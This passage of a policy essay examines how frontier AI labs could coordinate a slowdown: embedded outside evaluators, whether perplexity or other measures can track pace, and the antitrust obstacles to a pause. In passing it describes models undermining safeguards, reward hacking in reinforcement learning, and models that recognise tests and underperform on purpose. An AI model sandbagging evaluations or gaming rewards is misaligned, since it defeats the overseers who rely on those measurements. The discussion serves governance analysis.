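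The public wording covers very different situations. At a speed-up of 1.5, a lab does a year's ordinary research in eight months, and at 1.97 in about six. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

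Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

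Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is good if the evidence would teach rivals how to build models faster. It would be a weaker reason for hiding how fast Anthropic is moving, though the same evidence may reveal both.

### OpenAI's scheme

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task.

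Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

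Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models, but will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

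*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

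| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and labs have given METR access and free use of models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |
| What evaluators see | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
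| What they may publish | Their findings, with redactions but no veto | Their findings, with redactions and possible delays; from Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |
| How access could end | It is ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw it | Transluce's ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more |

OpenAI's scheme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

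OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The largest training run is one of the most useful things METR could examine. But Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly.

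The four assessors also differ in independence. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. Rivals would have reason to discount a favourable report from a firm that OpenAI might still buy.

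Google and Meta let METR examine internal models for its spring report, but the assessment lasted one month and gave METR no continuing presence. SpaceXAI did not take part, and METR doesn't name the company among its partners in such pilots. All three companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, but those auditors need not have anything like an employee's access.

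### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei offered bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Regulators keep examiners at the largest US banks all year, and the examiners can inspect whatever records they need. Unlike embedded evaluators, bank regulators can order changes, impose fines and remove managers when they find a problem, and US law makes it a crime to obstruct an examination.

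METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also noted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

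METR acknowledged in its spring report that the need for good relations with the companies had influenced which redactions it challenged, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its later disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that it will still criticise a company that gives it access. Legal powers do not guarantee firmness either. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make it fix them in time.

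An embedded evaluator can also hurt a lab by leaving. If Anthropic expelled METR now, its rivals would hear of it and wonder what METR had found. The spring pilot gave up that protection by letting companies leave silently. OpenAI's arrangement has a similar weakness, because rivals learn nothing when access ends on schedule, even if OpenAI declined to renew it for a bad reason.

Bank examiners don't publish most of what they find, and a bank never sees its competitors' examination reports. It doesn't need to, because it can rely on the regulator to restrain a reckless competitor. No regulator currently does this for the labs. If one lab exceeds an agreed pace, the others have to respond themselves, so they need to know that it happened.

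### Who learns what the evaluators find

Under both schemes, competitors see only what evaluators publish, after redactions and sometimes a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit, but it would make an agreement on pace harder to enforce.

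OpenAI's board committee will learn more than the public, and the company's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Governments might receive reports under a future law, but under these agreements reports go mainly to the company and the public. A finding can change what a rival does only if it reaches the rival by one of these routes.

An evaluator working in several labs could announce only whether each was keeping to an agreed limit, since rivals don't need the underlying evidence. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI is complying, and an evaluator who never raises false alarms reports no violation. If the evaluator would have caught 70 percent of violations, Anthropic's estimate should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77, which is above the 0.67 it needs in the original stag hunt. If the evaluator would have caught only 40 percent, the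 estimate rises to about 0.63, which isn't enough.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the disputes about Slack and approved employees matter to Anthropic as well as to the evaluators. Even an honest report that an evaluator found nothing will persuade nobody if the evaluator had narrow access.

How often evaluators report also matters. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate their concerns. With quarterly reports, a rival could learn of a violation nearly three months late. Notifying rivals immediately and sending the details later would shorten that delay without requiring evaluators to write more reports. The notice could go privately to competitors' chief executives, much as the nuclear industry handles its peer inspections.

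An evaluator that serves several labs also becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March that gave it paid access to public models, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. Fewer secrets have to leave a lab if evaluators work on its premises and equipment. Evaluators could still remember ideas from one lab and carry them to another, and OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

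### What perplexity measures

An evaluator can check compliance with a limit only if the labs agree on what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argued that a model gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, when it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In his view, other techniques mainly harness that intelligence, so progress in prediction should show how far AI has come.

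A model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a line of code contains four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually appeared probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4) / 4 = 0.805.

Perplexity is exp(0.805), or 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.556 and a perplexity of 1.74. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

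OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Better prediction also allows better compression, so 1,000 tokens of this code would take about 1,100 bits to store instead of 1,430.

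Pachocki wanted to base OpenAI's proposed limits on loss and other measurements, and to tie each limit to a milestone in labs' ability to monitor AI behaviour. Loss suits this purpose in some ways because it is a single number that researchers can calculate before a model has learned to act as an agent, so a lab could stop early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and said it could forecast how strong a model would be after pretraining.

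Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. This makes the disclosure a better signal than another endorsement of pacing, since a lab that planned to race in secret would rather hide its progress. But impressive figures can also attract investors, and OpenAI was seeking money at the time. Twelve days later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind" in the sort of exchange Osgood recommended.

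### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan argued that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable. Loss measures a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the comparisons he made using Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
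|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. So a lab could obey a limit on loss and keep improving its models. Nor could anyone use loss to confirm that Anthropic had slowed its reinforcement learning for safety, because the slowdown wouldn't affect the loss.

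His second objection was that labs could manipulate the score by changing how they train a model or format the test. Labs usually want good benchmark scores, but under a limit they would want worse ones. A lab could, for instance, leave out training data that resembled its test code, which would raise the loss without making the model much less useful. Each lab currently tests on its own code, so the trends are comparable between companies but the scores aren't.

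An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by running every lab's models on the same secret text. It would have to measure loss per character, since labs divide text into tokens differently, and it would need access to the versions of the models from before reinforcement learning. This test would be more intrusive than any a customer could run, but it needn't reveal how a lab trained its models.

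Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which it can sometimes get by cheating. Limiting pretraining could therefore slow the labs but make their models harder to trust.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as the best models improved overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the frontier gained 10 index points a year, a limit on perplexity would still allow about 5. Ivanov was unsure whether this applied to the leading labs, which might progress faster than the estimate if they moved people and chips from pretraining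 to reinforcement learning.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had proposed other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan wanted several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each company may also prefer a limit that would restrict its rival more. A lab skilled at reinforcement learning, as OpenAI showed it was with o1, could support a strict limit on pretraining without losing much, but the published curves don't show that this was OpenAI's reason.

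### Other ways to measure pace

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is harder to hide than loss because it requires chips and electricity. A competitor can count another lab's data centres, but it can't tell whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. An evaluator could get the correct figure from Anthropic's records, but would then have information the company considers commercially sensitive.

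A limit on compute also becomes looser as training methods improve. A lab that makes its training three times as efficient can stay within the limit and still build a model that would once have required three times as much compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute, though not necessarily the right one for pacing.

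Task-based tests examine the finished model, so they include the effects of reinforcement learning, and they expose little about how a lab works. But evaluators are running out of difficult tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To judge whether the model could automate research, METR also had to rely on trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. A lab trying to stay under a limit could train a model to underperform, or the model might recognise the test and underperform without being trained to.

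| Measure | What an evaluator could confirm to rivals | What it might expose | How a lab could speed up within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Strength before reinforcement learning | How good its pretraining is | More reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Size of a training run | Its chip budget and plans | More efficient methods |
| Task-based tests | Performance on known tasks | Abilities of unreleased models | Hiding ability, or improving at other tasks |
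| Research speed-up | How much AI accelerates the lab's work | Research methods and productivity | Choosing a low estimate |

The speed-up of research by AI comes closest to what rivals fear, since a lab that uses AI to build better AI could get far ahead before releasing anything. It is also the hardest to measure. METR and Anthropic's researchers looked at much of the same evidence and remained very uncertain about what it meant.

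Several measures together would be harder to evade than any one alone. A lab could get around a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning, but task-based tests should detect much of the improvement, and training records would show the extra computing. But with each added measure, evaluators would have more secrets to protect and labs would have more to argue about.

Cotra, who writes about AI risk, made the more basic objection in September that companies seldom make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could verify or disprove, so evaluators have little to audit. They could audit a numerical limit. For example, if a lab promised not to train past a stated loss until its monitors caught 95 percent of planted misbehaviour, an evaluator could check both figures and tell competitors whether the lab had kept its word.

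## Antitrust law and the lawsuit over the slowdown

A lab can decide by itself to stop training when a model reaches a stated loss, and to wait until its monitors are good enough. But competing labs that promise one another to do so may break antitrust law, and their customers can sue. On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four labs endorsed a slowdown, four subscribers filed such a suit.

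Governments use antitrust law to keep competitors from trusting one another. Members of a price-fixing cartel already have reason to distrust one another, because each could win customers by secretly undercutting the rest. Courts won't enforce the cartel's agreement, regulators punish firms that keep it, and the first member to confess often escapes a fine. Customers generally gain from this mistrust. But the same rules may hinder AI labs that want to reassure one another.

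### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that separate firms made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade. A lab that slows down on its own has made no such agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply.

An agreement need not be written or spoken. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names on it, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, because each distributor took part knowing that the plan needed the others.

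Antitrust law allows firms to watch and copy one another. If a petrol station raises its price and the one across the road follows, the two have not agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers pointed out that the regional phone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company might have had its own reasons for not expanding.

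In principle, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore slow down lawfully. Each does so because it can see the other's speed and expects a race if it cheats, so they don't need to communicate. But in a stag hunt, mutual racing can also sustain itself, and talking is the easiest way to move from racing to restraint.

A conditional offer to slow down is riskier. If a lab promised to slow down provided its competitors did too, and they did, a court could treat the promise as an offer and their slowdown as acceptance. The lab might face legal action even if no competitor responded. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused U-Haul, a truck rental company, of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. The FTC relied on a separate statute that doesn't require an agreement, and U-Haul settled.

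Osgood's method of reassurance fits antitrust law better than a conditional agreement does, because it starts with an unconditional concession. States can choose freely between the two, but American companies have a legal reason to prefer the unilateral concession, even though it leaves them more exposed if their rivals don't follow.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, a court must decide how closely to examine it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction could have achieved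 the same benefit.

Courts apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output. Under this rule, they condemn the agreement without considering any justification, because such agreements rarely help customers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause could fall into this group because it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

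The labs could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) to argue that some products need cooperation, but the precedent gives them only modest help. In that case, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge a limit on televised college football games because teams can't play one another without common rules, though it still found the limit unlawful. Labs depend on each other less than football teams do, since OpenAI can build a model without Anthropic's cooperation.

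### Why safety is a poor defence

Even under the rule of reason, a lab may not be able to defend a slowdown by arguing that it was for safety. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

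The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for quality and safety as well as for price. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all hurt people, but judges can't let manufacturers suppress competition to protect the public. An industry that believes it should be exempt has to ask Congress.

Judges also have practical reasons to refuse the argument. They would have to decide how much danger justifies how much lost competition, and almost any cartel could find some danger to cite. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit defeated a proposal to allow plastic conduit in an influential American electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they also packed the meeting with about 230 people recruited to vote against the proposal, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading steel manufacturer in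 *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

This rule is a problem for labs in a security dilemma, because their case for slowing down together is that competition makes each of them rush. The engineers lost with a very similar argument. The labs would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. For example, buyers find it hard to judge the safety of a complex model, so a common test could help them choose a safer one. A court could count that as a benefit, but this argument supports an agreement on testing much better than an agreement on speed.

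Felstead sees some merit in the view that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. No company can count on that, and Felstead points out that its lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve the pause.

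### The subscribers' case

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, subscribers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are seeking triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

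The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or confession, which conspiracy cases often depend on. They cite Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as the acceptance, and a statement on 15 September by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as the confirmation. Lehane said that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

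The plaintiffs also cite the companies' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs present as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies went ahead on purpose.

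Amodei's request is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful executive may ask for permission without believing the conduct is illegal. Treating such requests as admissions would also discourage companies from raising legal problems openly. Altman's remark about starting work to provide confidence in safety is also ambiguous, since it could mean inviting evaluators rather than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

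The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown harms subscribers by giving them less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said the danger was leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

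By early December the press had reported no ruling in the case. The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to anything. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion, and none of the four leaders said how much their company would slow down or for how long. The statements were too vague to reassure a suspicious rival, and that vagueness also makes them poor evidence of a conspiracy. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, since weeks of private talks go beyond the parallel conduct in *Twombly*. But it doesn't show what the labs discussed or whether they agreed to anything.

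Petitioning the government is another defence. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask for laws, even laws that would hurt their competitors. Much of Amodei's essay is a request of this kind. The plaintiffs have anticipated this defence by challenging only the alleged private agreement.

The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove harm. The labs kept releasing models that autumn, and nobody knows how good those models would have been without the pledges. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's own alignment tests, a reason separate from the pledges, and doing so arguably spared subscribers a bad product. The plaintiffs could get an injunction by showing a serious threat of harm rather than past losses, but they would still have to show that an agreement exists.

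If the plaintiffs won, damages could be large. To use invented numbers, if the labs had 20 million American subscribers paying $20 a month, and a jury decided that the slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less, the loss would be $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Tripled, that would be $720 million. A company valued at more than a trillion dollars could afford that, though business customers might bring larger claims.

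Any one defendant can end up owing nearly all of the damages, because US antitrust law doesn't let it recover a share from the others. Defendants therefore have a reason to settle early, and plaintiffs often ask those who settle to hand over evidence about the rest. A lab considering a pact has to trust its rivals to keep to the slowdown and, if they are sued, not to settle and hand over evidence against it.

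Legal risk of this kind can remove the incentive to cooperate in a stag hunt. In the example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose the expected legal cost of slowing down together is 0.5. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.5, and the trust threshold rises from 0.67 to 2/(0.5 + 2), or 0.80. If the cost reaches 1, mutual restraint is worth 3, the same as exploiting a restrained rival, and no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice.

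### Two cartels over cleaner cars

Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety, as two cases about car exhaust show. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution, while Los Angeles suffered from severe smog.

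The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to solve the smog problem faster. They shared patents on pollution controls without charging royalties, which meant that no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. The government alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, and that they had delayed some that were ready.

As one example of delay, the government alleged that the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved devices made by independent firms, which meant carmakers would have to fit some device to their 1966 models. The carmakers soon found that they could have their own ready in time.

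The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. They promised to license existing patents without royalties and not to restrain the development of pollution controls. When farmers sued over crops damaged by smog, an appeals court ruled that they had no antitrust claim, because they had not lost business in the market where competition had suffered. The same limit would probably apply in AI, where subscribers can sue over a slowdown but a bystander hurt by a reckless race would have to sue under a different law.

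The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel cars between 2009 and 2014. Their cars reduced nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. In doing so, they assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

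All three companies admitted their part. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Members of other cartels now have to worry that one of them will do the same.

The carmakers' conduct complicates the distinction between security seekers and greedy actors. They did not fear pollution controls, but they preferred mutual restraint because they could all save money if none had to offer a better device. AI labs could have the same motive. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a quarter on new models, mainly to take customers from each other. If both halve their spending, they may keep the same customers and each save $5 billion a quarter. A lab's willingness to join a slowdown therefore does not prove that it fears the technology.

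How a lab uses the time and money it saves by pausing would be more informative about its motive. A frightened lab would spend much of both on safety, while a cartel member would keep them. An evaluator could check how many researchers and chips each lab had moved to safety work during a pause.

The labs' proposal also differs from both cartels in what would be held back. The carmakers held back protective technology, and people breathed dirtier air as a result. Labs that paced would delay the dangerous product so that protective technology could catch up. In the car cases, competition would also have served public health, so they offer no guidance on what a court should do when the two conflict.

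The European carmakers' case suggests how to write a safety standard. The carmakers assured one another that nobody would exceed the legal minimum by much. If labs agreed on a minimum set of safeguards, each could still compete by offering more, as Amodei's race to the top requires. If they also agreed not to advertise or adopt better safeguards, they would repeat what the carmakers did. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, including work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and on the fluid's quality.

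European law is both stricter and more flexible than American law on agreements to slow development. Article 101 of the EU treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, but it allows those that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Labs could try to fit a safety pause into that exception, but they would have to prove each condition, and the benefit would have to reach the affected customers as well as the public.

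### Four kinds of pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the most detailed plan for a coordinated pause. Under the plan, labs test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. The labs investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends mainly on who promises to pause, and to whom.

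In the voluntary version, each lab decides whether to pause, under pressure from the public. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because the labs make no agreement. But each lab also gets little reassurance, because its rivals have promised nothing.

In another version, the labs sign an agreement to pause. Each lab then has a definite commitment to rely on, but this version is also the most likely to break the law, because competitors are promising one another to limit what they supply. A court could condemn the agreement under the per se rule without considering the danger that led to it.

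In a third design, each lab signs its own contract with a mutual auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt separately with a central company, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among them because each knew that the others had to take part.

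An auditor could lower the antitrust risk by only reporting results. If it announced that one lab's model had failed a test and left the other labs to decide what to do, no lab would have promised to stop. This would work best if the other labs were already inclined to pause and mainly lacked information, but it would do little to restrain a greedy lab.

Under the last version, a law requires labs to test their models and pause when they find specified dangers. Felstead thinks this largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. A legal penalty for racing would also lower the trust threshold in the stag hunt, from 0.67 to 0.33 if the penalty were 1 and to zero if it were 2.

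Felstead notes that the other designs basically conflict with antitrust law. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. If companies signed the kind of careful arms-control treaty that a student of the security dilemma would recommend to states, it would be close to a complete written record of a cartel.

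### Ways to get permission

The labs could ask for several kinds of legal protection, some of which already exist. The easiest to obtain is agency guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests reviving them with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies later opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work between labs. The revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

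Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter suits a detailed proposal better than general guidelines do. Getting one can take months, though in 2020 the Department promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days. A favourable letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

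Congress passed the original version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, which made joint research such as SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, easier. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks AI safety research could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to pause. He proposes that Congress add an exception for restrictions clearly linked to reducing risk, with time limits and a public review process.

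A full exemption would protect labs from antitrust suits by customers and states as well as by federal agencies. Felstead's model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Such protections can expire. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap measure was keeping the law's protections in place only until 11 December. Labs that relied on a similar exemption for a long-term pact could lose it in the middle of a pause.

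The president could use an older law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The government must supervise the companies' meetings, and the president would have to decide that slowing AI served the national defence.

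| Route | What it could protect | Could it cover an agreement on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Safety work in general, from federal agencies only | Only by explaining when the rule of reason applies |
| Business review letter | One specific plan, from the Justice Department only | Yes, but customers and states could still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, from the per se rule and triple damages | No, unless Congress amends it |
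| Defense Production Act agreement | Conduct the government has approved and supervises | Possibly |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever conduct Congress names, from all plaintiffs | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |
| Legal duty to pause | Conduct the law requires | Yes |

Informal government approval does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by saying that officials knew about it and tacitly approved. President Trump signed the White House Accord, but it creates no legal requirement, so his signature would probably not protect the labs if their meetings on standards led to an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

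### The dispute over an exemption

Federal officials have given the labs little encouragement. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out. The article describes their request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

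Some members of Congress were more receptive. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued the day after the report.

Critics outside the government share the administration's suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and argues for structuring safety talks differently until Washington provides real leadership. The carmakers' history gives such critics good reason to worry. An exemption permits companies to slow down without requiring them to, so they could use it only when a pause suited them commercially. They would also be exchanging plans in private, and it might be hard to tell a conversation about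 safety from one about release dates and prices.

The charge of moat-digging fits a voluntary pause less well than it fits an antitrust exemption that lets the leading labs set standards their smaller competitors can't meet. If only the leading labs slow down, developers outside the agreement can catch up.

A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an exemption, though Ferguson implies otherwise. A security seeker would prefer a law that binds everyone, but might want permission to coordinate until Congress passes one. A company interested only in profit might also ask for both, so the terms it wanted would reveal more about its motives than the request itself. A cartel would have little use for an exemption that expired after a year, covered only pauses triggered by a failed test, and required a government official to attend the discussions.

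In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from antitrust specialists of varied politics on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most of those quoted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, and two suggested business review letters.

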